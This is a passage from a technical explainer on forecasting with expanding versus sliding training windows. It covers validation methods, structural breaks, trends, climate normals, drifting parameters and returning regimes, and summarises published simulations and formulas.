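The final model always trained on the full estimation set, so the methods differed in how closely they followed the matching rule. The table shows the share of that set that each fold trained on. It also shows the average estimation variance relative to the final model's, as implied by the formula ks²/n for a stable process.

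| Method | Training share | Relative estimation variance |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window over ten blocks | 10% | 10 |
| Expanding window over ten blocks | 10–90% | 3.1 |
| Repeated holdout | 60% | 1.7 |
| Single holdout | 70% | 1.4 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 90% | 1.1 |

A single holdout is a fixed-origin test. Repeated holdout picks ten random dates, trains on a fixed length of data before each date and tests on the data just after it. It therefore works like a long sliding window with randomly chosen origins.

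Repeated and single holdout gave the most accurate estimates on the real series. Methods that kept the time order, including expanding and sliding windows, tended to overstate the later error, as the training shares would suggest. Cross-validation tended to understate it. Cerqueira and colleagues note that an earlier study of Twitter data found the same two tendencies.

The results depended on whether the series were stationary. A statistical test classed 31 of them as stationary and 31 as non-stationary. On the stationary series, ordinary shuffled cross-validation ranked first and repeated holdout second. On the non-stationary series, cross-validation was among the worst methods and the two holdout methods were the best. The share of data used for training can explain the ranking on the stationary series, but not on the non-stationary ones. Shuffled cross-validation trains on data from after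 the test date, so when conditions change, its models have already been fitted to the conditions they are tested on.

Cerqueira and colleagues also simulated three stationary processes, generating 1,000 series of 200 observations from each. In a process where each value depended on the previous three, the most accurate method was an expanding window with a gap between training and test data, followed by sliding and expanding windows without a gap. In a moving-average process, where each value depends on the current and previous random shocks, these three methods ranked last and cross-validation ranked first. In a seasonal process, the methods performed similarly. So even with stationary data, the share of data used for training doesn't determine which estimate is most accurate.

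The comparison provides little evidence about sliding windows of a sensible length. The block version trained on a tenth of the data, but its error was used to estimate the error of a model trained on all of it. A fair test would also measure the later error of a model retrained on the same short window.

In a smaller experiment, Li generated 3,000 random returns and trained a model to predict the sum of the next 20 returns from smoothed past returns. Because the returns were unpredictable, the true correlation between forecasts and outcomes was zero. Averaged over eight runs, an expanding window with a 20-period gap gave a correlation of 0.017 (standard error 0.015), a holdout on the last 20 percent gave 0.044 (standard error 0.028), and shuffled five-fold cross-validation gave 0.318. The expanding window's estimate was more precise than the holdout's because its test periods covered half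 the sample rather than a fifth. The experiment can't reveal learning-curve bias, since more training data wouldn't help to predict random returns.

An analyst choosing between several models needs to know their relative performance, which an accurate estimate of one model's error does not quite provide. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) therefore judges estimation methods by how well they identify relative performance.

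*Temporal cross-validation impacts multivariate time series subsequence anomaly detection evaluation* (Hespeler, Moriano and colleagues, 2025) compared the two windows directly, though for detecting faults in vehicle network data rather than for forecasting. The sliding window gave higher median scores and less variation between folds. Its higher scores are not necessarily more accurate, because some of the advantage may come from the data it was tested on. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which rises with the share of faults in the test data, even for random guessing. That share ranged from 0 to 100 percent across the folds and differed between the two schemes.

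## Errors after a structural break

The formula for squared bias and estimation variance shows how quickly forecasts under each window recover from a structural break.

### One break, forecast by forecast

Suppose the mean of a series shifts permanently by one noise standard deviation (d = s) after observation 100. Each forecast is the average of the training data, and the sliding window holds 20 observations. The table gives the excess error in units of s².

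| Observations since the break | Expanding window | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the break | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 0 | 1.010 | 1.050 |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.953 |
| 10 | 0.836 | 0.300 |
| 20 | 0.703 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.050 |
| 358 | 0.0499 | 0.050 |

The row for zero observations shows the first forecast after the shift. Both windows then contain only old data, so both forecasts are off by the full shift, as they would be with any other window. After 10 new observations, half the data in the sliding window are new, which halves the bias and cuts the squared bias to a quarter. After 20, the bias is gone. The expanding window's bias takes 100 new observations to halve, and its excess error falls below 0.05s² only after 358, which is about 90 years of quarterly data or 17 months of trading days.

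The expanding window takes even longer to make up for its earlier errors. The sliding window's squared biases total 7.2s² over the 20 forecasts it needs to recover, while the expanding window's total approaches about 100s². Once the expanding window becomes more accurate than the sliding window, it gains less than 0.05s² per forecast, so its total error since the break would drop below the sliding window's only after about 1,800 forecasts, provided no other break came first.

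Smaller shifts favour the expanding window. If the mean moves by 0.5s, the expanding window needs 134 observations after the break to bring its expected error below 0.05s². If the mean moves by less than about 0.24s, the 20-observation window never has the lower expected error, because its extra variance outweighs the bias it avoids.

### Where the break falls in the evaluation period

A test average mixes forecasts from before, during and after the recovery, so it depends on when the break came. The table below is for a series of 200 observations, where the test scores the forecasts of observations 101 to 200. It compares the expected excess error averaged over the test with that of the next forecast, again in units of s² and for a shift of one standard deviation.

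| Break after observation | Expanding, test average | Expanding, next forecast | Sliding, test average | Sliding, next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 50 | 0.133 | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.511 | 0.255 | 0.122 | 0.050 |
| 150 | 0.384 | 0.568 | 0.122 | 0.050 |
| 190 | 0.102 | 0.908 | 0.112 | 0.300 |

The expanding-window test overstates the excess error of the next forecast by a factor of two if the break comes at the start of the evaluation period, and understates it by a third if the break comes in the middle. The sliding-window average is the same in both cases because the evaluation period contains all 20 forecasts made during its recovery.

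A break just before the end of the sample also produces the wrong ranking. With the break after observation 190, the expanding window has the lower average error in the test, although its next forecast has three times the excess error of the sliding window's. This happens because most of the scored forecasts come from before the break, when the expanding window was better. The sliding window has the lower average only if at least 12 observations follow the break.

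### The best window after a break

A forecaster who knew the date and size of the break could calculate the best single window. As shown earlier, old observations should make up a share s²/(2d²v) of it, where v is the number of observations since the break. The best length is therefore

n* = v/(1 − s²/(2d²v))

This applies if 2d²v is greater than s² and n* does not exceed the number of observations available. Otherwise the forecaster should use all the data. Clark and McCracken derived the same formula for regressions, with d²/s² replaced in the same way as in their combination weight.

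Suppose the mean shifted by 0.3s, 10 observations have arrived since, and 100 older ones are available. The formula gives a window of about 22, of which 12 observations are old. The excess errors are:

- 0.100s² with only the 10 new observations
- 0.072s² with the best window
- 0.083s² with all 110 observations

Even the full history gives a smaller error than a window of only post-break data, because an average of 10 observations is so noisy. When the formula applies, the best window has a smaller excess error than the post-break window, and the percentage reduction is half the best window's share of old data. Here that share is 56 percent, so the reduction is 28 percent. Under the formula, the reduction is always below 50 percent and is close to zero for large breaks. If the mean had shifted by a full standard deviation, the best window would be 10 or 11 observations long and would reduce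 the excess error by at most about 2.5 percent.

### When old data help

The three conditions under which Pesaran and Timmermann proved old data more useful (a small break, a rise in the noise at the break and few observations since) all matter for the simplest decision, whether to add one old observation to v new ones. Let the noise variance be s₁² before the break and s₂² after it. The old observation differs from the new mean by d² + s₁² in mean square, and including it lowers the expected error if

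d² + s₁² < s₂²(2 + 1/v)

Adding an old observation to the training window is more likely to help when the break is small, the old data have little noise, or there are few observations after the break. If the variance is the same before and after the break and there are 10 new observations, adding one old observation helps as long as the shift is less than 1.05 standard deviations.

The best number of old observations to include depends strongly on v. After a shift of 0.3s, the best window includes all 100 old observations when there are 5 new ones, 12 when there are 10, and 6 when there are 50. Less noise in the old data mainly increases the benefit of including them. If the noise before the break had been half as large in the earlier example, the best window would include about the same number of old observations, but its excess error would fall from 0.072s² to 0.054s².

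Pesaran and Timmermann derived a similar formula for a regression on one predictor, averaged over the values the predictor might take. In this regression, old data are more useful if the predictor varies little compared with the noise, because a change in its coefficient then affects the forecast less. If the predictor varies as much as the noise and its coefficient changes by 0.3, the best window after 10 new observations is about 30 long instead of 22. An estimated slope is less precise than an average, so it gains more from extra data.

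These proofs assume that the predictors are unrelated to the noise at every date. This assumption fails whenever a model forecasts a series from its own past. Estimates from short samples are then biased even without a break, and extending the window back past the break can reduce both the bias and the variance.

Nocciola (2019), in *Finite sample forecast properties and window length under breaks in cointegrated systems*, simulated pairs of series whose long-run relationship changed. With 10 observations since the break, adding the first few old observations made the forecasts worse, and the error peaked at four or five old observations. It then fell steadily, and the best window included 100 old observations, the most Nocciola tried. With 100 observations since the break, the best window included only two or three old ones. The formula for a mean also predicts that the best window includes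 fewer old observations when the break is less recent, but it does not predict the early rise in error. Because of that rise, a forecaster who adds a few old observations and sees no improvement may stop too soon.

### Simulations with one break

Pesaran and Timmermann simulated a series that depended on its own previous value and on the previous value of a second series. The coefficient on the second series rose from 1 to either 1.5 (the smaller break) or 2 (the larger one) after 25, 50 or 75 observations. They simulated 5,000 datasets for each kind of break and made a single forecast at the end of 100 observations. The table shows how much each method lowered the MSFE of that forecast compared with an expanding window.

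| Method | Smaller break at 25 / 50 / 75 | Larger break at 25 / 50 / 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Post-break data, true date known | 8.9 / 19.7 / 25.0% | 29.8 / 52.2 / 63.1% |
| *With an estimated break date* | | |
| Post-break data | 4.3 / 13.8 / 13.7% | 28.1 / 51.3 / 60.0% |
| Best window by formula | 4.0 / 13.2 / 12.4% | 27.7 / 50.2 / 57.1% |
| Start date with lowest past error | 5.5 / 14.1 / 12.3% | 28.2 / 51.2 / 43.6% |
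| Inverse-MSFE weights | 4.5 / 9.8 / 9.0% | 16.6 / 25.5 / 23.3% |
| Equal weights | 4.6 / 10.6 / 12.0% | 19.0 / 31.0 / 33.9% |
| *Without a break date* | | |
| Start date with lowest past error | 5.7 / 16.7 / 17.2% | 27.0 / 50.7 / 44.1% |
| Inverse-MSFE weights | 8.1 / 15.6 / 12.7% | 26.6 / 33.0 / 23.6% |
| Equal weights | 6.9 / 17.5 / 20.9% | 27.5 / 45.4 / 43.7% |

Every method beat the expanding window. After the smaller break, averaging without a break date worked best. After the larger break, which is easier to date, dropping the old data worked about as well as any other method, and much better than the others when the break was late. Choosing the start date by past error did less well after late breaks because the shortest window it can choose still starts before observation 75.

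Even with the true break date, the formula for the best window did slightly worse than dropping all the data from before the break. This does not contradict the theory, because even the smaller break was large. The second series varied so much that a change of 0.5 in its coefficient moved the forecast by a root mean square of about 1.1 noise standard deviations. For a break that large, the formula adds almost no old data, so these simulations hardly test small breaks, where old data should help most.

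Clark and McCracken included sliding windows of fixed length. In 1,000 simulated datasets, the series at first depended on its own previous value, with a coefficient of 0.3, and on a second series, with a coefficient of 0.5. Both coefficients fell to zero after observation 80 or observation 60. The next table gives the change in MSFE relative to an expanding window, averaged over forecasts of observations 101 to 140.

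| Method | Break at 80 | Break at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window of 20 | −5.5% | +1.1% |
| Sliding window of 40 | −11.1% | −7.5% |
| Data after an estimated break | −5.9% | −5.6% |
| Best window, estimated | −6.9% | −6.4% |
| Best combination, estimated | −7.2% | −6.5% |
| Shrinkage, estimated break | −5.7% | −5.3% |
| Bayesian averaging, equal probabilities | −12.2% | −9.6% |
| Bayesian averaging, 70% on no break | −7.4% | −6.8% |
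| Exponential weights, γ = 0.99 | −8.2% | −7.3% |
| Best window, break known | −12.6% | −9.6% |
| Best combination, break known | −14.0% | −10.2% |

The 20-observation window's MSFE was 5.5 percent lower than the expanding window's after the later break and 1.1 percent higher after the earlier one. The short window's MSFE was about 1.19 in both cases because it contained only post-break data from the first forecast on. The expanding window's MSFE was 1.25 with the later break and 1.17 with the earlier one, which gave it 20 more post-break observations. A longer evaluation period also favored the expanding window. With the break at 80, the short window's MSFE was 7.8 percent lower than the expanding window's over 20 forecasts and 0.2 percent higher over 100.

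The expanding window matched the 20-observation window's accuracy much sooner here than in the example with a shifting mean, because estimating three coefficients from each window at least triples the shorter window's excess error.

When only the coefficient on the second series fell to zero, again with the break at 80, the 20-observation window raised the error by 1.2 percent and the 40-observation window lowered it by 6.4 percent. The 40-observation window worked well in all these cases, but Clark and McCracken point out that an arbitrary window does well only if its length happens to suit the timing of the break.

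Results in individual datasets also varied a good deal around these averages by chance. When both coefficients changed at observation 80 and the comparison used 40 forecasts, the 20-observation window beat the expanding window in 62 percent of the datasets, and the 40-observation window beat it in 84 percent.

### Changes in the noise alone

If only the noise changes at the break, data from before it don't bias the forecast, and dropping them usually makes the forecast less accurate. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, the standard deviation of the noise rose from 1 to 4 after 75 of 100 observations. Dropping the pre-break data raised the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) by 17.4 percent when the break date was known and by 20.7 percent when it was estimated.

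If a break raises the noise variance from 1 to 16 for the last 25 of 100 observations but leaves the mean unchanged, the average of all 100 has a variance of 0.0475, while the average of the last 25 has a variance of 0.64. A forecaster who used only the last 25 would discard the most precise observations.

Old data can improve forecasts even when they are noisier than recent data. When the standard deviation fell from 1 to 0.5 at the same point, dropping the old data at the true break date raised the MSFE by 13.6 percent. The variance of a plain average is 0.0081 with all the data and 0.0100 with only the last 25 observations, because old observations outnumber new ones three to one. Using an estimated break date raised the MSFE by only 0.8 percent, because the break test is designed to detect changes in coefficients and rarely detected this change in variance.

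A forecast's mean and the uncertainty around it may therefore need different data. Pesaran and Timmermann advise estimating the mean from the full history but basing the uncertainty on the variance since the break. Averaging validation errors from before and after the break has the same problem, whether the training window expands or slides. If the unavoidable noise has risen, the earlier errors make the next forecast look more accurate than it will be.

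### The difficulty of dating a break

Suppose the forecaster must choose between the full history and only the data since the break. With m old observations and v new ones, dropping the old data lowers the expected error if

d² > s²(1/m + 1/v)

The right side is the variance of the difference between the new average and the old one, so the shift has to be larger than one standard error of its estimate. With 100 old and 10 new observations, the threshold is 0.33s.

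Shifts near this threshold are hard to detect. If the true shift equals one standard error, a conventional test at the 5 percent level detects it in only about 17 percent of samples, even if the analyst knows the date. A significant result also doesn't prove that the break is large enough to matter. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, therefore designed a test of whether the shift exceeds the threshold. With a known date, the estimated shift must be about 2.6 standard errors from zero, compared with 2.0 in a conventional test for any break.

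If the forecaster must also estimate the date of the break, the shift has to be larger for dropping old data to improve the forecast. Boot and Pick calculated the threshold for large samples. The last two columns convert it into the size of the shift for a series of 200 observations.

| Position of the break | Threshold in standard errors, date estimated | Shift needed, date estimated | Shift needed, date known |
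|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of the sample | 2.99 | 0.59s | 0.20s |
| 50% | 1.95 | 0.28s | 0.14s |
| 85% | 1.18 | 0.23s | 0.20s |

The threshold is highest for early breaks because the estimated date tends to be too late, so the window excludes good data. For a late break the estimate tends to be too early, so the window includes some old observations, which can help. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, the average estimate was also too early, at 62, when the larger break came after observation 75. When the smaller break came after observation 25, the average estimate was 16, mainly because the test had trouble finding the break. With 200 observations and the larger break in the middle, the average estimate was within two observations of the true date.

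Clark and McCracken's test also missed breaks. When both coefficients fell to zero at observation 80, the test detected no break at any of the first 20 forecast origins in 25 percent of the datasets.

Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derived the best weight for each observation. With a single known break, all observations before the break get one weight and all those after it get another. According to Boot and Pick, uncertainty about the break date made these forecasts much less accurate, and averaging the weights over possible dates helped.

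### Breaks too recent to test for

Break tests need some data on each side of a possible break, so they usually exclude break dates in the last 5 to 15 percent of the sample. With 200 observations, a standard test can't detect a break in the last 10 to 30, although the expanding window's forecasts are worst soon after a break.

In *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013) test for a structural break after every new observation, adjusting the critical values for repeated testing. Their forecaster uses all the data until the test signals a break, and takes the date of the signal as the date of the break. Five periods later, the forecaster begins to shift weight in equal steps from the model fitted to all the data to one fitted only to data since the signal.

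They compared this monitoring with simpler methods in 500 simulated datasets per case. Forecasting ran from observation 100 to 150, and the intercept of the process rose from zero at observation 110. The table shows the change in root mean squared error relative to an expanding window. The monitoring row is for the version that finished switching to the new model after about 20 periods.

| Method | No break | Rise of 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
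|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window of 20 | +9% | +2% | −12% | −25% | −32% |
| Sliding window of 60 | +2% | −1% | −7% | −12% | −16% |
| Average over all windows | +1% | −2% | −10% | −16% | −21% |
| Exponential weights, γ = 0.95 | +4% | −2% | −13% | −23% | −29% |
| Monitoring | 0% | 0% | −1% | −5% | −9% |

Monitoring did not raise errors when there was no break, but it reduced them only slightly after one, because the test took time to signal and the waiting period and gradual switch then used up much of the 40 periods that remained. The sliding window of 20 observations, which needed no signal, reduced errors far more after large shifts but raised them the most when nothing changed. Averaging over all windows raised errors by 1 percent without a break and did better than the 60-observation window after every shift.

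Monitoring is also unsuitable when breaks keep coming. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2011), in *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change*, analysed a series whose mean jumps with probability p each period, by a random amount with variance u², and stays at the new level until the next jump. In long samples, the jumps add about the following to the expected squared error:

- Tpu²/3 for an expanding window of T observations
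- 7Tpu²/54 for an average over all windows, or about 39 percent as much
- wpu²/3 for a sliding window of w observations

After a single break, the expanding window's error shrinks as new data arrive. If the mean keeps jumping, the error grows without limit because the current mean moves further from the old levels. Suppose the mean jumps every 50 periods on average (p = 1/50), and the jumps have a standard deviation of u = 0.5s, where s is the standard deviation of the noise. The expanding window then has an excess error of about 0.34s² after 200 observations and 1.7s² after 1,000. A sliding window of w observations has an estimation variance of s²/w, so a shorter window increases this variance but includes less data from before recent jumps. The best length is s√(3/(pu²)), or about 24 observations, which keeps the excess error near 0.08s².

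The sliding window loses much of this advantage when the forecaster must estimate more than a mean. In simulations where the mean jumped every 20 periods on average, by up to 1 in either direction, a 20-observation window lowered the root mean squared error by 43 percent. The same window raised the error by 5 to 7 percent in another set of simulations, where each break changed the coefficient on the previous value to a new one drawn from between −0.4 and 0.4. The increase was in that range whether breaks came every 10 periods or every 100.

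## Errors under trends, gradual change and returning regimes

After a single break, all the old data are off by the same amount. Under a trend, older observations are further off than newer ones, so an average of past values lags the current level by an amount that depends on the age of the data.

### The same trend under three models

Suppose the mean of a series rises by b each period and the noise is independent with variance s². The average of the last n observations estimates the mean at the middle of the window, which lies (n + 1)/2 periods before the forecast date. The bias is therefore b(t + 1)/2 for an expanding window with t observations and b(w + 1)/2 for a sliding window of length w. With b = 0.05s, t = 100 and w = 20, the squared bias is 6.38s² for the expanding window and 0.28s² for the sliding window.

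A forecaster who fits a straight line instead has no bias under either window. The only excess error is the estimation variance, which for the next observation is

2(2n + 1)/(n(n − 1)) × s²

The variance from estimating the coefficients is 0.041s² with 100 observations and 0.216s² with 20, so the ranking of the windows reverses. This variance is close to 4s²/n, twice what the rough rule ks²/n gives for two coefficients, because the forecast date lies beyond the end of the data, where an error in the slope affects the forecast most.

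The table gives the excess error of these forecasts in units of s², along with a forecast based on differencing.

| Forecast | Expanding window, 100 observations | Sliding window, 20 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Average of past values | 6.39 | 0.33 |
| Straight line | 0.041 | 0.216 |
| Last value plus average change | 1.02 | 1.11 |

Under a trend, the sliding window is therefore more accurate than the expanding one only if the model leaves the trend out. Even then, a window of 20 observations is too long here. The best average uses the last 9 observations and has an excess error of 0.17s². A fitted straight line needs at least 25 observations to have a smaller error.

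The validation average is also misleading when the model ignores the trend. If the forecast origins run from 20 to 99, the expanding window's excess error averages 2.64s² but is 6.39s² for the next forecast. The sliding window lags the trend by the same amount at every origin, so its average test error also applies to its next forecast if the trend continues.

### Differencing and methods that cannot extrapolate

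Differencing replaces each value with its change from the previous one. If the series rises by b per period on average, the changes have a constant mean of b, so their sample average is an unbiased estimate of b. Adding that average to the last value gives a forecast of the next one.

How well this works depends on whether the noise is temporary or permanent. In the table it is temporary, so the last value is a noisy estimate of the current level, and its noise adds about s² to the error whatever the window. But if shocks are permanent, so that the series is a random walk with a trend, the last value is the right starting point. The excess error is then the variance of the changes divided by n − 1. This is about 1 percent of that variance with 100 observations and 5 percent with 20, so the expanding window has the lower error, as it does for a constant mean.

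Hassler and Pohle (2019), in *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity*, cite simulations by Smith and Yadav (1994) of series whose shocks fade very slowly or not at all. In these simulations, differencing too much reduced accuracy only slightly, and by less than differencing too little could. Smith and Yadav's models allowed for correlation between successive changes, which the simple forecast in the table ignores. With temporary noise, an unusually high value produces a rise followed by a fall, and a model that captures this pattern can avoid most of the added error. Hassler and Pohle recommend fractional differencing of order 0.5, a halfway step that subtracts a combination of past values with slowly fading weights.

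Regression trees can't extrapolate a trend. A tree divides the training data into groups by their inputs and forecasts the average outcome of the new case's group. Its forecast can therefore never exceed the highest outcome in the training data. If none of the inputs is related to the date, each group mixes old and new observations, and the forecast lags much as a plain average does.

If a regression tree takes the date as an input, the next forecast falls into the group with the latest dates. When that group holds the last 20 observations, the tree gives the same forecast as a 20-observation sliding average, even if it trained on 100, so the size of the group matters more than the length of the training window. Random forests and boosted trees also give the same forecast for every date after the latest date at which they split. A forecaster can avoid this by differencing the series first,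 or by fitting a line and training the trees on the residuals.

### Climate normals in a warming climate

Meteorologists face this choice when they calculate climate normals, the averages that define typical weather for a place and time of year. The standard normal is a 30-year average. According to *On the Estimation of Climate Normals and Anomalies* (Proietti and Giovannelli, 2025), the World Meteorological Organization says the length was chosen mainly because only 30 years of data were available when it first made the recommendation. People use normals both as a fixed reference and as a forecast, and in a warming climate the 30-year average is too cold a forecast.

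*Estimation and Extrapolation of Climate Normals and Climatic Trends* (Livezey, Vinnikov and colleagues, 2007) calculates the size of the error under a steady trend. It uses the bias formula above, extended to longer horizons. The table shows its results for noise that is independent from year to year. Errors in the estimated normal are squared and given in units of s², where s is the standard deviation of the noise.

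| Trend per year | 30-year average, final year | 30-year average, ten years later | Best length and error, final year | Best length and error, ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01s | 0.05 | 0.09 | 28 years, 0.05 | 22 years, 0.09 |
| 0.02s | 0.12 | 0.27 | 17 years, 0.08 | 13 years, 0.18 |
| 0.03s | 0.22 | 0.57 | 13 years, 0.11 | 9 years, 0.29 |
| 0.05s | 0.56 | 1.53 | 10 years, 0.15 | 6 years, 0.56 |
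| 0.10s | 2.14 | 6.04 | 6 years, 0.23 | 3 years, 1.54 |

The later date matters because weather services published normals two or three years after the data ended and then used them for a decade. Livezey and colleagues treat an error of 0.25 as the largest that users should accept. In many parts of the United States, seasonal temperature or rainfall had changed by one to three standard deviations in 30 years, or about 0.03s to 0.10s a year. At those rates, the error of the 30-year average exceeds the limit well before the decade ends. The best length is somewhat longer if successive years are correlated, because each year then adds less information. With a trend of 0.05s a year and a correlation of 0.5, it is 12.5 years instead of 9.6.

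Fitting a straight line to the whole record is a risky remedy, because global temperatures changed little from about 1940 to the mid-1970s and then rose. Livezey and colleagues therefore proposed a "hinge", which is flat until 1975 and follows a straight line after that. The years before 1975 help to set the line's starting level without flattening its slope.

To calculate the value of the hinge, suppose a record follows this pattern exactly. The data run from 1940 to 2004, and the mean is constant until 1975 and then rises by 0.05s a year. The next table gives the excess error of a forecast for 2005.

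| Model | Training data | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Average | All 65 years | 1.37s² |
| Average | Last 30 years | 0.63s² |
| Average | Last 9 years | 0.17s² |
| Straight line | All 65 years | 0.27s² |
| Straight line | Last 30 years | 0.14s² |
| Hinge at 1975 | All 65 years | 0.11s² |

On average, the line fitted to all 65 years has only 43 percent of the true recent slope. Fitting only the last 30 years removes this bias, and the hinge does better still because it uses the older data correctly. In simulations by Livezey and colleagues, the hinge also beat a line fitted to the last 30 years at every horizon up to ten years, and its advantage grew with the horizon. But to use the hinge, the forecaster has to know the shape of the change. The choice of 1975 came from studies of global temperature, and some local records differ. In north-central Montana, winter temperatures seem to have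 risen abruptly in the late 1970s and then levelled off.

### Tests on temperature records

Shorter averages improve forecasts of real records less consistently than the theory suggests. *The Role of Climatological Normals in a Changing Climate* (Trewin, 2007) compared averages of 1 to 30 years ending in 1990 at Australian weather stations with the averages for 1991 to 2000. For surface measurements, the error generally fell as the averaging period grew to between 10 and 15 years, then levelled off. A 30-year average was clearly worse than a shorter one only for air pressure, where the best length was 11 years.

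Trewin also compared averages of the latest years with averages of the same number of years drawn at random from 1961 to 1990. For temperature, the latest years predicted better when the average covered 10 to 20 years, which shows that recent data helped even when the amount of data was the same. With fewer than 10 years, the random selection did better, probably because consecutive years tend to share the same temporary conditions.

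Higher in the atmosphere, averages of about 4 to 12 years predicted temperature best, and longer ones did steadily worse. The records have a large step in the early 1980s, much of it caused by changes of instrument. A short window helps in such a case even if the climate has not changed, because the old readings are not comparable with the new ones.

Earlier studies that Trewin reviews found that averages over 5 to 15 years worked best for mean temperature in the United States, and averages over 5 to 20 years for daily highs and lows in India. One of them, by Huang and colleagues (1996), separated the effect of shortening the average from the effect of updating it every year. When all stations had to use the same length, any length from 10 to 30 years worked about equally well, and almost all of the improvement on the standard normal came from annual updating. A 30-year sliding window may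 therefore be adequate if it is updated every year. WMO now recommends moving the reference period every ten years.

Wilks and Livezey (2013), in *Performance of Alternative "Normals" for Tracking Climate Changes*, tested 11 alternatives to an annually updated 30-year average on US temperatures from 2006 to 2012. The average of the latest 15 years was the best single method overall, although the hinge did well in spring and summer. Trend models therefore did less well than the calculations above would suggest. But the evaluation period was only seven years, and using many stations does not make up for that, because stations across a country share much of their weather.

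A forecaster can also compromise between an average and a trend. Proietti and Giovannelli correct the average for a local trend but shrink the correction, because estimating the slope adds variance. In the first example in this section, with a trend of 0.05s and a window of 20, the average has an excess error of 0.33s² and the trend line 0.22s². Applying 62 percent of the estimated trend correction lowers the excess error to 0.15s², but that percentage depends on the true slope, which a forecaster would have to estimate. MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, compared methods on a temperature series for 1864 to 2099 that joined observations to climate scenarios. Several methods worked well throughout, and MeteoSwiss preferred a trend line from local linear regression, partly because it is flexible and easy to explain.

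### Parameters that drift

Parameters may also wander without a steady direction. Suppose the mean moves each period by a random amount with variance u², independent of earlier moves. This is the randomly jumping mean that Eklund, Kapetanios and Price analysed, with a small jump in every period. Their result implies that a sliding window of w observations has an excess error of about

wu²/3 + s²/w

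A medium length is therefore best, here w = √3 × s/u, or about 1.7 times the ratio of the noise to the drift. Doubling the drift halves the best window, while doubling the slope of a steady trend shortens the best window for an average by only about 37 percent.

The table gives exact excess errors in units of s². The last column is for exponential weights with the best value of γ, the factor by which an observation's weight falls with each period of age.

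| Drift per period (u) | w = 5 | w = 20 | w = 60 | All 200 observations | Best window | Best exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02s | 0.20 | 0.053 | 0.025 | 0.032 | 0.023 (w = 87) | 0.020 (γ = 0.98) |
| 0.05s | 0.21 | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.17 | 0.059 (w = 35) | 0.051 (γ = 0.95) |
| 0.1s | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.12 (w = 17) | 0.11 (γ = 0.90) |
| 0.2s | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 2.69 | 0.25 (w = 9) | 0.22 (γ = 0.82) |

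With very slow drift, using all 200 observations beats a 20-observation window. With the fastest drift, it has about eight times the error.

Pesaran and colleagues derived the best weights for this kind of drift and found that, in long samples, they are nearly exponential. The sliding window's sharp cut-off costs it about 15 percent in excess error. The best γ depends only on the ratio δ = u/s:

γ = 1 + δ²/2 − δ√(1 + δ²/4)

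That ratio is hard to estimate when drift is slow. Successive changes in the series have a correlation of −1/(2 + δ²), which is −0.5 without drift and −0.4975 when u = 0.1s. A forecaster would need hundreds of thousands of observations to detect this difference from the correlation alone, but estimates that use the whole pattern of the series do better.

The window length doesn't have to be exact. A window half or twice the best length raises the excess error by about 25 percent. With u = 0.1s, any length from 10 to 30 is within about 15 percent of the best. Hassler and Pohle say the same balance between drift and estimation error is probably why a medium-sized sliding window worked best in their forecasts of inflation and volatility.

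Estimating a regression may require a longer window than estimating a mean. If all k coefficients drift in the same way, the estimation variance and the error from drift both grow roughly k-fold, and the best length stays the same. If only one coefficient drifts, only the estimation variance grows, and the best length rises by a factor of about √k, or about 2.4 for six coefficients. A forecaster who modelled the drift in that one coefficient could keep the old data for estimating the other five.

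### When an old regime returns

A forecaster who uses a short window drops old data on the assumption that past conditions will not return. If they do return, the dropped observations would have been the most useful ones.

Suppose a series has two regimes, A and B, whose means differ by one noise standard deviation. Regime A governs observations 1 to 60, regime B governs observations 61 to 100, and then A returns. The table gives the excess error of three forecasts, again in units of s². The last column is for a forecaster who knows which regime governs each observation, including the next, and averages all past data from the next observation's regime.

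| Forecast origin | Next regime | Expanding window | Sliding window, w = 20 | Regimes known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | B | 0.575 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 99 | B | 0.377 | 0.050 | 0.026 |
| 100 | A | 0.170 | 1.050 | 0.017 |
| 105 | A | 0.155 | 0.613 | 0.015 |
| 120 | A | 0.119 | 0.050 | 0.013 |

When A returns, the sliding window contains only data from B, so its forecast is off by the full difference between the regimes. The expanding window's forecast is off by 40 percent of the difference, because 60 of its 100 observations come from A. Twenty periods later, the sliding window's forecast no longer has this error, but the expanding window's error never disappears completely because it always averages over both regimes. A forecaster who knows the regimes has a small error at every origin in the table, because they can combine data from all the periods in which a regime occurred.

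The choice between the two windows depends on how long the regimes last. If A and B alternate and each lasts L periods, the expanding window's forecast settles halfway between the two means, with an excess error of 0.25s². The 20-observation window has an estimation variance of 0.05s², and its squared biases after each switch add up to about 7.2s². If L is at least 20, its average excess error is therefore 0.05s² + 7.2s²/L per forecast, which is lower than the expanding window's when regimes last more than about 36 periods. With the best window length, the threshold falls to about 25 periods. The brief changes in the best predictor of flight delays were similar, since they usually ended too soon for a short memory to help.

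A test with few switches can easily make the wrong window look better. Over the 60 forecasts from origin 60 to origin 119, the average excess error is 0.29s² for the sliding window and 0.46s² for the expanding window. Over the last 20 of those forecasts, it is 0.41s² for the sliding window and 0.14s² for the expanding window.

Some regimes follow the calendar, so the forecaster can identify them without a statistical model. A climate normal for December averages 30 past Decembers and leaves out the other months, even though the latest November is more recent than any of those Decembers. A shop can treat the weeks before Christmas the same way, but it needs a long history because each year supplies only one example.

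### Inferring the regime and weighting the data

A Markov-switching model, which Hamilton introduced in 1989, can estimate an unknown regime. It assumes that the chance of moving to another regime depends only on the current one. It estimates the probability of each regime for every past observation and for the next period. The standard forecast is the average of the estimated regime means, weighted by the probabilities for the next period.

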